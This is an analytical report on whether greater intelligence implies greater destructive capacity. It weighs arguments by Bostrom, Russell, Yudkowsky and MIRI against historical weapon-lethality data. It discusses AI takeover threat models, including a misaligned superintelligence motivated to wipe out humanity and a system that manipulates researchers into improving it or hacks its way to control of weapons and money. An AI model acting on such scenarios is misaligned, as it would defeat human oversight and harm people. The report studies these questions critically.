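# Does greater intelligence mean greater destructive capacity? The argument from human power and its weak points

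## What intelligence, power and destructive capacity mean

Humans can destroy far more than any other animal can, and many writers attribute this to human intelligence. They infer that a machine much more intelligent than any human could destroy even more.

Introductions to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often begin with humanity's triumph over other species, as Grace notes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), and conclude that something more intelligent would triumph over humanity in turn. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk to the survival of humanity.) This inference concerns what such a machine could do, not what it would want. An agent, meaning anything that acts, such as a person, organisation or machine, can be capable of great harm without wanting to do any.

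Power is the ability to bring about effects in the world, whatever its source. A general has power because soldiers obey, a billionaire because sellers accept money, and a chemist partly because of what she knows. Grace lists money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness, alongside intelligence, as things that help an agent gain power. She also counts "power" and "control" among the vague concepts in this debate. A broad definition is useful here because defining power as only what comes from thinking would settle in advance how much thinking matters.

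Superintelligence is usually defined, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Müller and Cannon quote this definition in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). From here on, "human performance" means that of the best individual humans, so a system could be superintelligent and still fall short of what humanity does collectively. "Virtually all" excludes specialized systems such as chess programs, which beat every human player but can do nothing else. Grace uses "superhuman" in a weaker sense, for a system somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

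Comparisons of destruction often involve very large ratios, which are convenient to express in orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousand is three orders of magnitude larger than one.

### Four measures of destructive capacity

Destructive capacity is the harm an agent could cause if it tried, which may be far more than the harm it does cause. A state that keeps nuclear missiles for decades without firing them has enormous destructive capacity, even though it kills nobody with them. A precise claim about capacity also needs to specify a starting position and a period of time. Someone with savings and no weapon can do little harm this afternoon, but could do much more after a month in which to buy weapons.

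There are at least four ways to measure destructive capacity: the greatest harm an agent could do, the cost per unit of harm, the time from decision to damage, and the number of people needed. A state arsenal and a lone attacker differ on most of these.

| Measure | State with a nuclear arsenal | Lone attacker with a firearm |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest possible harm | Millions of deaths | Tens of deaths, in the worst cases |
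| Cost per unit of harm | Vast total cost, spread over vast possible harm | Small total cost, spread over small possible harm |
| Speed | Years to build, under an hour to deliver | Days or weeks to prepare, minutes to carry out |
| People needed | Many thousands | One |

The cost row is the least intuitive, so an example with invented figures may help. Suppose an arsenal costs $100 billion and could kill 100 million people, while an attacker spends $5,000 and kills five. Each death costs $1,000 in both cases, but the arsenal's ceiling is 20 million times higher, so two agents can be equal on one measure and differ enormously on another.

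Developing a new weapon can take a very large number of people. Grace estimates that the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years. Her figure covers the people who invented and made the weapon, but not the crews who later keep an arsenal ready.

The measures can also change separately over time. When a state replaces bombers with missiles that carry the same warheads, it gains speed but its ceiling stays the same. Adding warheads raises the ceiling without reducing the number of people the arsenal needs. A cheaper firearm lowers the lone attacker's cost and changes very little else.

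The claim that "AI will increase destructive capacity" is therefore incomplete until its author names a measure. A machine that let one person do the work of a team of fifty would reduce the number of people needed, but it might not make the worst possible outcome any worse. A machine that invented a new kind of weapon might make that outcome worse and still need factories and a large workforce. The original inference, that more intelligence means destruction on a larger scale, is most naturally a claim about the worst possible outcome, but arguments for it often concern cost or the number of people needed.

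### The definitional dilemma

Intelligence is the hardest of these words to define, and the inference depends on it more than on any other. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared ten definitions by psychologists and found that in all of them an individual deals with an environment, pursues some objective, and must adapt because it cannot know the environment fully in advance. Their summary became one of the most widely quoted definitions in AI: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still lists it among the candidates for a universal definition.

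This definition of intelligence is a problem because it overlaps with the definition of power. An agent that achieves its goals in many settings brings about the effects it wants in many settings, which is very nearly what it means to be powerful. "More intelligent, so more powerful" then becomes true by definition, and no fact about brains or history could be evidence against it.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), Dwarkesh Patel describes a conversation in which someone asked him what intelligence was. He gave a definition much like Legg and Hutter's. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel accepted that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and wrote that by that standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

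Legg and Hutter have a partial defence, because they never equated intelligence with success. If the test were survival or number of offspring, they say, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. They also describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says yes wins the note. By the thirteenth round any sensible player says yes, unaware that the questioner will shoot anyone who does so on this round. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. That player would be lucky, and Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent choice.

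Their formal measure has this distinction built in. An environment, in their sense, can be as small as a coin game: two coins spin, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess earns a reward. They score an agent, π, on every environment, μ, that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight. The sum of the weighted rewards is the agent's "universal intelligence". Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it collects a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere.

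In this scheme an army or a secret police is part of the environment, and every agent faces the same list of environments. Stalin's score would depend on what he would have done in each of them, not on his actual command of the Soviet state. The Stalin objection therefore fails against the formal measure, even if it holds against the one-sentence version.

It still does not justify the inference. An agent with a higher score still, by definition, collects more reward on average from the same starting positions. But the average covers an infinite list of environments, and the real world, if it belongs there at all, is one complicated entry with a tiny weight, so a high score guarantees nothing about how the agent would do in it. The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects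 the preference for simple ones, and different weights could reverse the ranking of two agents. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute K for every environment.

The alternative is to define intelligence as abstract reasoning. The psychologist Lewis Terman called it the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and Patel describes it as the ability to manipulate concepts and rotate shapes. This definition doesn't mention success, so the argument is no longer circular. But the link to power now needs evidence, and Patel doubts that the evidence would support it. He suggests that extreme power may correlate even less with this ability than with height, and he attributes power mainly to authority and trust. The comparison with height is a guess for which he gives no data, but it could be checked.

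An author who does not choose between the two definitions can end up using both. The author may use the first to argue that a more intelligent machine would be more powerful, since under that definition it must be, and then cite scores on mathematics and programming tests to show that machines are becoming more intelligent. Those scores are evidence only for intelligence in something like the second sense.

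### Two notions of intelligence in the case for existential risk

Müller and Cannon make a similar objection to the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. They reconstruct it with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They are willing to accept each premise, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

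They argue that "intelligence" in the first premise means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given end. If both premises concern general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful, because humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and a greater intellect should be able to do the same. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the loss of control becomes hard to explain, because a chess program, for example, has no information about the world beyond the board and so no obvious way to threaten anyone. They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to work out what the problem is as the battle changes and may decide to lose one fight to win the war.

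The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He could think of no aspect of intelligence, including reasoning about ethics, that does not serve some goal. A superintelligent machine built to win at Go could consider whether killing everyone would be bad. But its only standard is the number of games won, so it might correctly conclude that the killing made no difference by that standard. Häggström allows that the answer might change if there are objective moral truths for such a machine to discover.

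Most of this dispute is about goals, and destructive capacity does not depend on which side is right. A machine that reflects on a lethal goal and gives it up was still capable of pursuing it. Müller and Cannon grant that a highly capable instrumental AI could cause "very significant damage" if people design or use it badly. They accept that this might amount to a catastrophic risk, a category that also includes very large and lasting damage short of extinction.

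Their question about the chess program bears on capacity. An agent that can only play chess, however well, has almost no ability to do harm, so any definition of intelligence that is to support the inference has to require breadth. Their complaint about shifting meanings also applies. In "humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent", "intelligent" tends to cover everything mental that separates people from chimpanzees, including a talent for learning from one another, but in "machines will soon be more intelligent than humans", it tends to mean performance on tasks that someone has set. The step from the first sentence to the second is valid only if the word means the same thing in both.

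### Ability at cognitive work

To avoid circularity, this report uses a definition between the two extremes. From here on, intelligence means ability at cognitive work such as learning, prediction, planning and invention, separate from the resources and authority an agent holds. This is close to mainstream psychology. Legg and Hutter cite a statement signed by 52 experts that describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, problem-solving and quick learning. They preferred to treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, because other kinds of mind might succeed by means that humans lack. That choice is sensible for a theory of all possible agents, but here it would merge the supposed cause with the result it is meant to explain.

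The definition also covers more than abstract reasoning. A reader who replied to Patel objected that he had treated intelligence as mainly scientific and technical ability, when power often depends on a wider set of skills. Many of these skills are cognitive, such as predicting how a rival will respond or finding the words most likely to persuade a committee. But the committee's existing trust in the speaker and the speaker's access to the committee are resources.

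A good plan is one that works, so measuring intelligence by the quality of plans still involves success. But a judge can score a plan without giving the planner any control over the world. Two planners can receive the same facts and the same imaginary budget, and a third party can carry out both plans or check them against what happened. The better planner has shown more intelligence but may have gained nothing by it. A machine that planned better than every human, but whose output nobody read, would be highly intelligent and nearly powerless.

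Comparing agents is harder. Because intelligence has many dimensions, Häggström takes "more intelligent" to mean better on at least one of them and worse on none. By that rule, a machine that programs better than any human but plans worse than most is neither more nor less intelligent than they are. Superintelligence avoids this problem because it is ahead almost everywhere, but there is no agreed unit for measuring how far ahead. IQ can't provide one, because an IQ score only places a person within a human population whose average is set at 100. On the scale common in the United States, with a standard deviation of 15 points, an IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average, far beyond what the tests were built to measure. "A thousand times more intelligent" has no testable meaning until someone specifies a task and a way to score it.

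## The argument, premise by premise

If intelligence means ability at cognitive work, the claim that greater intelligence brings greater destructive capacity needs evidence. Its supporters most often cite human history.

### Four statements of the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky tells that history as a fable in *The Power of Intelligence*. The essay is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he co-founded that now calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence. In the fable, predators five million years ago had teeth, claws and strong muscles, and their prey had shells, horns and venom. Each species kept to its own niche, and none ever won. Then came animals with none of these weapons or defenses, which Yudkowsky calls the "Squishy Things". Their fingers were too weak to break a tree, and their bodies could not get hot enough to melt metal.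 If someone had seen a film of a nuclear explosion and known that a life form on Earth had caused it, they would not have suspected the Squishy Things.

Yudkowsky aims the fable at people who think that an AI without a robot body can do nothing interesting. Some of them say that intelligence is no match for a gun, and he replies that it took intelligence to invent guns. Others ask where an AI would get money, and he answers that the first humans had no money either.

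In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues more cautiously that humans owe their dominant position to distinctive capabilities of their brains, so a machine that surpassed those brains in general intelligence could become very powerful. Humanity's fate would then depend on the machine, as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's notes on the book, Bostrom thinks that slightly better mental faculties allowed humans to pass on culture better, and he infers that much greater intelligence would bring extreme power.

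Bostrom divides that power into six "cognitive superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system with one of these might be able to use it to acquire others. A participant in the reading group suggested that a system with superhuman powers of manipulation could persuade AI researchers to improve it. Only technology research leads directly to new weapons. Manipulation, hacking and economic productivity are ways to gain control of weapons, money and labour that already exist.

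Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, calls the comparison with gorillas "the gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes, in a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's review, that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have essentially no future except the one humans allow them. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside substantially more intelligent machines. Russell also compares the world to a larger chess board, in remarks that MIRI quotes. Even on a laptop, chess programs beat every human player, and he expects machines eventually to make better moves than humans in the world too, because they will take in more information and look further ahead.

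The most quantitative version of the argument is in *The Problem*, a 2025 essay that Rob Bensinger wrote with colleagues at MIRI. They ask readers to picture a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than humans. They call this a minimum because computers could be faster still, and might also have better thoughts and share them more efficiently. They calculate that the nation would make two hundred years of scientific progress every week. They argue that its better technology would let it defeat humanity, just as a 21st-century military would defeat an 11th-century one.

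The arithmetic is right, with some rounding. Ten thousand weeks is about 192 years, so the thousand years between the two armies would take a little over five weeks. But the scientists would have 192 years to think, which equals 192 years of scientific progress only if a small nation discovers as much per year as the whole world does, and if discovery depends on thinking alone. MIRI concedes that test cycles would slow the nation down.

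The factor of ten thousand is an assumption. MIRI gives the weekly figure just after noting that transistors switch millions to billions of times faster than synapses, but the figure doesn't come from that ratio. A speed-up of ten million would give about 192,000 years of thinking per week. Nobody can work out how fast a machine would think from switching speeds alone, because a transistor switching is a far simpler event than a thought.

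### Five premises

These statements rest on five premises, which their authors mostly leave implicit:

1. Humans can destroy more than any other animal can, by several orders of magnitude.
2. Human intelligence explains this gap.
3. The relation continues above the human level, so an agent more intelligent than humans would be able to destroy more than humans can.
4. AI systems can become far more intelligent than humans.
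5. Such a system could turn its advantage in thinking into physical effects.

The conclusion that an AI system could have far greater destructive capacity than humans follows from premises 3, 4 and 5. The first two premises are evidence for the third, because if intelligence brought humans enormous power, it should bring a more intelligent agent even more.

Russell (2022) puts this argument in one sentence in *If We Succeed*. Human intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species, people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and so people will face the problem of keeping power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. He states premises 2 and 4 but leaves out 3 and 5. In the standard approach to AI that he describes, a machine counts as more intelligent the better its choices are likely to serve its goals, and power is the ability to achieve one's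 objectives whatever other agents want or do. The omission is easy to miss because these definitions, like Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition, make the link between intelligence and power almost automatic.

Premise 1 is the least disputed. A group of chimpanzees can kill perhaps ten of its neighbours, and a nuclear arsenal could kill millions of people, a difference of at least five orders of magnitude. But this compares societies. An unarmed person would probably lose a fight with a chimpanzee, so it matters whether a single AI system corresponds to one human or to a whole society. MIRI assumes the latter when it pictures an AI as a nation.

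Premise 4 is an assumption from here on, although its supporters do argue for it. Russell asks what evidence could show that no physical arrangement of atoms can outperform the human brain. MIRI points out that the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. It also cites the board game Go, where within about a year programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

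It makes sense to assume premise 4 because the dispute about it is mostly about engineering and dates. Settling that dispute would not show whether greater intelligence brings greater destructive capacity, even though the argument would fail if premise 4 were false.

Premise 4 has to be limited to cognitive ability. MIRI defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". A machine with greater military capacity than humanity can by definition do more damage than humanity, so under MIRI's definition premise 4 already includes the conclusion.

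### The analogy with other species

One form of the argument draws the analogy that AI would be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the research group AI Impacts calls this the "second species argument". The group summarizes it as the claim that humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive and coordination abilities, that AI will in effect be a species with abilities superior to humans', and that AI will therefore dominate humans in the same way.

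This extrapolates from one case, because only one species has built a technological civilization. Chimpanzees and humans give two points on a curve, and many curves pass through two points. Power might keep rising steeply with intelligence. It might level off soon after the human level, if humans already get most of the benefit that thinking can bring. Or it might jump once, when a species becomes able to build on its ancestors' inventions. In that case, going beyond human intelligence might add much less power than going from chimpanzee to human did.

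Other animals don't fit a pattern in which power rises steadily with intelligence. AI Impacts observes that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, but it is not clear that elephants have dominated beetles. A supporter can reply that intelligence brings great power only once it is sufficient for language and technology. This reply defends premise 2 but weakens premise 3, because if humans gained their power by crossing a threshold, their history is poor evidence about what happens far above it. In a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected more generally to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

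The analogy also depends on intelligence explaining human power, but there are other possible explanations. Humans have hands that can shape tools and are unusually good at throwing and long-distance running, so Yudkowsky's soft-bodied animal was less helpless than he makes it sound. Culture is a more important alternative. AI Impacts lists the objection that human dominance may come from storing and communicating information rather than from the cognitive abilities of individuals. A participant in the reading group similarly objected that general intelligence is not obviously what improved human cultural transmission.

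Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), calls the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". He thinks people can reasonably debate whether intelligence best explains human control over other species, and adds that this control has limits. But he notes that non-human agents could also form groups and invent technology, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks culture would protect humans. The same point makes the analogy less exact, because chimpanzees never had libraries or factories, while humans would have the same libraries as the AI and, at the start, all of the factories.

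*Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction from 2016, uses lions in place of chimpanzees and includes an objection to its own comparison. Human civilization can do what it likes with lions, but a single human among a pack of lions, with no materials for making anything, would die. A single AI among humans might be just as vulnerable. The FAQ answers that the AI, unlike the lone human, would have an entire civilization and its technology to manipulate. The objection applies to premise 5, and the strength of the answer depends on how much of that civilization the system can reach.

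Russell's chess board is also an analogy, from a game to the world, but it fails for a different reason. Chess players start with equal forces, see the whole board and use no resources to move. A program that starts with a king and two pawns against a full set of pieces will lose to any competent player, however well it calculates. In the real world, humans start with nearly all the pieces. MIRI argues that a much smarter opponent would be harder to hold off in the real world than in chess because it would have far more possible moves. Russell himself said in a talk that the real world is bigger and much more complicated than a Go board. The extra complexity gives the machine more options, but it also makes their results harder to predict.

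### From invention to weapons

The argument also has a mechanistic form, in which more intelligence yields more invention and some inventions are weapons. This form doesn't depend on comparisons with other species. Bostrom (2009) gave an early version when he described human brain power as arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization. If he is right, an enormous supply of additional brain power would speed up technological development in general, including the development of weapons. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, makes a related argument about scientific understanding in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024).

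AI Impacts lists a version of the argument called "catastrophic tools": some non-AI technologies would threaten humanity if anyone developed them, and AI will both speed up their development and widen access to them. Faster development could increase the greatest possible harm, while wider access mainly reduces the money or the number of people needed to cause harm.

The mechanistic form doesn't need premise 2 in full. Even if hands, culture and luck explain most of humanity's advantage over gorillas, a machine that invents faster than humans do could still develop dangerous weapons sooner than they would. The comparison of elephants with beetles doesn't count against this form either, since neither animal invents weapons. This form does need evidence that thinking contributed to the weapons humans already have. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) counts nuclear war, engineered pandemics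 and AI itself among the existential risks that general intelligence creates. The link is especially clear for nuclear weapons, because physicists had to understand fission before anyone could build a bomb, although building one also required factories.

Military history supports the last step, from better technology to victory. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, describes the Battle of Hastings in 1066, where a few thousand Norman and allied troops defeated an army drawn from a much larger kingdom. The Normans used shock cavalry and combined different kinds of troops, and the Anglo-Saxon military system was poorly adapted to this. But there is no reason to think that the Normans were more intelligent than the Anglo-Saxons. The same is true of MIRI's two armies, since people in the 21st century have much the same brains as people in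 the 11th. The modern army's advantage is a thousand years of accumulated inventions. Neither example, then, is evidence that intelligence brings technology.

Supporters of the mechanistic form disagree widely about speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction. If "a few years" means four, progress would be 25 times faster than normal. MIRI's figure of ten thousand is 400 times that. Dangerous inventions could appear at either speed, but governments would have years to respond at the lower speed and days at the higher one.

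The objections that apply to the mechanistic form concern the links between its steps. Invention may be limited by a step slower than thinking. If that step is experiments, more intelligence helps only to the extent that it makes experiments faster or reduces the number needed. The weapons may also be impossible, or very hard to make. AI Impacts notes that technologies catastrophic enough to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with relatively advanced AI. Davis's objection applies too, since inventions could become harder to find as fast as the inventor becomes more intelligent.

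Another objection is that a brilliant inventor need not control what it invents. In an essay on AI as "normal technology", quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide intelligence into capability and power. They expect control to remain mainly with people and organizations even when AI is very advanced. If they are right, the machine would gain little power from its inventions, and premise 5 would fail for a system acting on its own. The machine's owners would still have the weapon designs, so total destructive capacity could grow.

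### Capacity and motive

A prediction of harm needs a claim about motivation as well as capacity. MIRI makes two separate claims about the danger, that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) would be motivated to act in ways that wipe out humanity, and that it would be able to do so. The philosopher Gregor Betz makes a similar division in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), his reconstruction of Bostrom's argument. One premise is that a superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on earth under its control, and another is the orthogonality thesis, which treats goals as separate from intelligence.

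A machine's capacity sets an upper limit on the harm it can do, but the expected harm also depends on how likely it is to use that capacity. Suppose one machine could kill a billion people but would never try, while another could kill a thousand and has a one-in-ten chance of trying and succeeding. The expected number of deaths is zero for the first and a hundred for the second.

Humans evolved a drive to survive, compete and reproduce as well as the ability to plan, and their treatment of gorillas reflects both. An AI might have the planning ability without the drive, which the species analogy makes easy to overlook. In a related objection, AI Impacts points out that more powerful countries do not wipe out the less powerful ones they arguably control, and that most colonized countries eventually gained independence. This is good evidence against the prediction that the stronger party always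 destroys the weaker, but weak evidence about capacity, because a country can be able to destroy another and never do it.

Writers who predict catastrophe therefore add an argument about goals. Russell argues that people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly, so a highly competent machine will pursue a flawed version of them. MIRI argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and control, which would bring a misaligned system into conflict with humans. Both arguments still depend on the machine being powerful enough to cause serious harm.

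The motive could also come from a person. A system that only answers questions and has no goals of its own could still design a weapon for someone who intends to use it.

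## How far destructive capacity has grown and how far it could still go

Premise 1 is that humans can destroy several orders of magnitude more than any other animal can. The size of the gap varies greatly with what one counts.

### Humans and other predators

Humans outdo other predators at hunting by only about one order of magnitude. In *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators*, Darimont, Fox and colleagues (2015) collected 2,125 estimates of the share of a prey population that a predator kills in a year. Humans killed adult prey at up to 14 times the median rate of other predators, with the widest gap at sea. Fishing removes about 14 percent of the total weight of adult fish each year, according to Science News' *Seeing humans as superpredators*, so the median predatory fish takes about 1 percent. On land, humans killed large carnivores at nine times the rate of other predators but killed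 deer and other herbivores at about the same rate, according to *The human super predator revealed* (2015), a press release from the Raincoast Conservation Foundation, which took part in the research.

The ratio of 14 compares people with other predatory species one at a time, as Sustainable Fisheries UW's *The unique ecology of human predators* points out. If twenty species each ate 1 percent of a fish stock, together they would take more than fishers taking 14 percent. That total matters for managing fisheries. The ratio is modest, but it is the right figure for Premise 1, which compares one species with another.

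Humans may also have exterminated many species with little more than spears and fire. Between roughly 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, most of the largest land mammals of Australia and the Americas died out, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and a marsupial the size of a rhinoceros. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom et al., 2014) maps 177 extinct species of large mammal country by country. Losses were heaviest where humans arrived late and lightest in Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside them. Climate had at most a weak effect, and only in Eurasia.

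Mathew Stewart and colleagues (2021) reached a different result in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines in North America*. They used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period to estimate population size, and found that large herbivores declined as temperatures fell, not as human numbers rose. This doesn't rule out hunting as a cause. Large mammals breed slowly, so a few people could have pushed them into decline without becoming more numerous, and the same kinds of animal had survived earlier swings in climate. Both causes probably played a part in some places. Even if humans did most of the killing, it took them centuries or millennia, so their destructive capacity, measured by speed, was still very low.

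### From swords to hydrogen bombs

The several orders of magnitude in premise 1 come from weapons. Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and military historian, tried to quantify them for the US Army in the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964). His lethality index is roughly the number of people a weapon could disable in an hour under ideal conditions, with a target always available. For most weapons he multiplied six factors:

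Index = strikes per hour × targets per strike × chance that a hit disables × range factor × accuracy × reliability

The range factor is 1 plus the square root of the effective range in thousands of yards. A machine gun of the First World War could fire about 16,000 rounds an hour, allowing for overheating. Each round could hit one person, with a 0.8 chance of disabling them. The gun's range of 600 yards gives a range factor of 1.775. Dupuy put its accuracy at 0.7 and its reliability at 0.8. The product is about 12,700. For a sword, he assumed 100 blows an hour, with one in five disabling somebody, which gives 20.

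| Weapon | Lethality index |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
| Longbow | 34 |
| Arquebus (an early gun) | 10 |
| 18th-century flintlock musket | 47 |
| Mid-19th-century rifle | 154 |
| First World War machine gun | about 12,700 |
| French 75 mm field gun | 340,000 |
| Second World War fighter-bomber | about 3 million |
| 20-kiloton nuclear bomb | 48.6 million |
| One-megaton nuclear bomb | 661.5 million |

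Scores on the index rose unevenly and sometimes fell. The arquebus scored half as much as the sword, and even after more than two thousand years of development in hand weapons, the flintlock scored only a little over twice as much as the sword. The one-megaton bomb came about two and a half centuries after the flintlock became the standard infantry weapon and scored 14 million times higher than the flintlock, although human brains had hardly changed over that period. From sword to bomb, the index rose by about seven and a half orders of magnitude.

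Many of the inputs to Dupuy's scores are guesses. He wrote that he chose the constant in the range factor "somewhat arbitrarily and intuitively". For explosives he assumed a crowd with four square feet per person, so the score for the one-megaton bomb implies 661.5 million people standing shoulder to shoulder on 95 square miles. A city with 25,000 inhabitants per square mile would have about 2.4 million people in that area. For nuclear weapons he counted only the blast, not heat, radiation or the means of delivery.

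Published scores for the largest bombs differ by more than a factor of ten. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The deadliest weapon of all time* (2022) gives 210 billion for the B-41, a 25-megaton American hydrogen bomb. Extending Dupuy's 1964 method to 25 megatons gives about 5.7 billion, or about 1/37 of that figure.

Explosive energy is easier to measure. A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons. The largest conventional bombs, such as the American MOAB, release as much energy as about 11 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons, more than a thousand times as much.

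The next factor of a thousand took less than nine years. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that its designers expected 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing, but it turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, much faster than expected. An agent's destructive capacity can therefore exceed its own estimate, in this case by a factor of two and a half. In 1961 the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb yet, at 50 megatons, after its designers had halved the yield to reduce fallout. That bomb released about 4.5 million times as much energy as the MOAB.

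The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its energy because a blast spreads in three dimensions while a city covers two. The radius of damage grows with the cube root of the yield, and the area with the square of that radius. Dupuy's figures follow this rule closely. He gave a 20-kiloton bomb a radius of 1.5 miles and a one-megaton bomb a radius of 5.5 miles, so 50 times the energy destroys about 13 times the area. By the same rule, the Soviet bomb would destroy roughly 27,000 times the area that a MOAB would, a ratio about two orders of magnitude smaller than the ratio of their energies.

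A new weapon does not always raise the death toll at once. In March 1945, nearly 300 American bombers burned a large part of Tokyo with incendiaries and killed about 100,000 people. Five months later, a single bomber killed a similar number at Hiroshima with an atomic bomb. The new weapon first reduced the number of aircraft and crews needed to destroy a city.

### Deadlier weapons, similar losses

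Armies survived the growth in weapon lethality by spreading out. If losses had kept pace with Dupuy's lethality index, modern armies would have been destroyed within hours of meeting. Dupuy compared typical forces of 100,000 soldiers from four periods. Such a force occupied about 8 square miles in the Napoleonic Wars, 10 in the American Civil War, 140 in the First World War and 1,727 in the Second World War. Over the same period, the combined lethality index of its weapons rose from 5.5 million to 1,280 million. Lethality grew about 233-fold and area about 215-fold, so lethality per square mile barely changed.

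The rifle of the Civil War scored more than three times as high as Napoleon's muskets, yet Dupuy found that armies in the two wars lost almost the same percentage of their men in an average battle. The rifle's longer range kept armies further apart. Dupuy put losses in very intense fighting at about 20 percent a day in 1918 and 18 percent in 1944, but warned that such figures are hard to compare, because a Napoleonic battle was often over in a day and a modern one can last for months. Longer-term data from the Dupuy Institute, which continues his work, support his finding. The average daily casualty rate has mostly fallen since 1600, with exceptions in the 19th century. In the institute's data for the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, losses of soldiers and tanks resembled those in intense battles of the Second World War.

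In *Military Power*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (2006) developed this into a theory of modern land warfare. He argues that by 1914 firepower had made it suicidal to move large formations across open ground. Armies responded with what he calls the modern system, a combination of cover, concealment, dispersion, suppressive fire and small units that manoeuvre independently. The system is difficult to learn, and armies that fail to master it suffer more as weapons improve. When both sides have mastered it, results have changed surprisingly little over the past century.

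Estimates of destructive capacity based on equipment alone can therefore be very inaccurate. Before the 1991 Gulf War, academics, officers and government analysts predicted American casualties. Biddle reports that the closest estimate was more than twice the actual figure, most were over ten times too high, and some official projections were more than 200 times too high.

Artillery allows a more direct comparison of weapons with results. In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), Biddle calculated that Ukrainian guns, aided by drones and some guided shells, had inflicted about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds. The figure was about three in the Second World War and two in the First. Yet Defence IQ's *Advanced ISR sensors and their impact on 'Military Power'* reports that he considers weapons in general several orders of magnitude more lethal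 than in the First World War. The figure of eight assumes that artillery caused 85 percent of Russian casualties and that Ukraine counted those casualties correctly. Armies tend to exaggerate enemy losses, so the true figure may be lower, which would widen the gap between lethality and results. But the estimate dates from August 2023, before attack drones replaced artillery as the cause of much of the killing.

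Dispersion has two limits as a defense. First, armies need time to learn it. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization found that armies typically adopted a weapon 15 to 20 years after its invention and took even longer to use it effectively. Second, a city cannot spread out as an army can. Biddle's theory excludes nuclear war and the bombing of civilians. The 1964 study concluded that the atomic bomb was the only weapon whose invention had by itself altered the balance of power, and that with every other weapon the change came from new tactics. The military record is good evidence that better weapons need not kill more soldiers, but it gives little reassurance about weapons aimed at whole populations.

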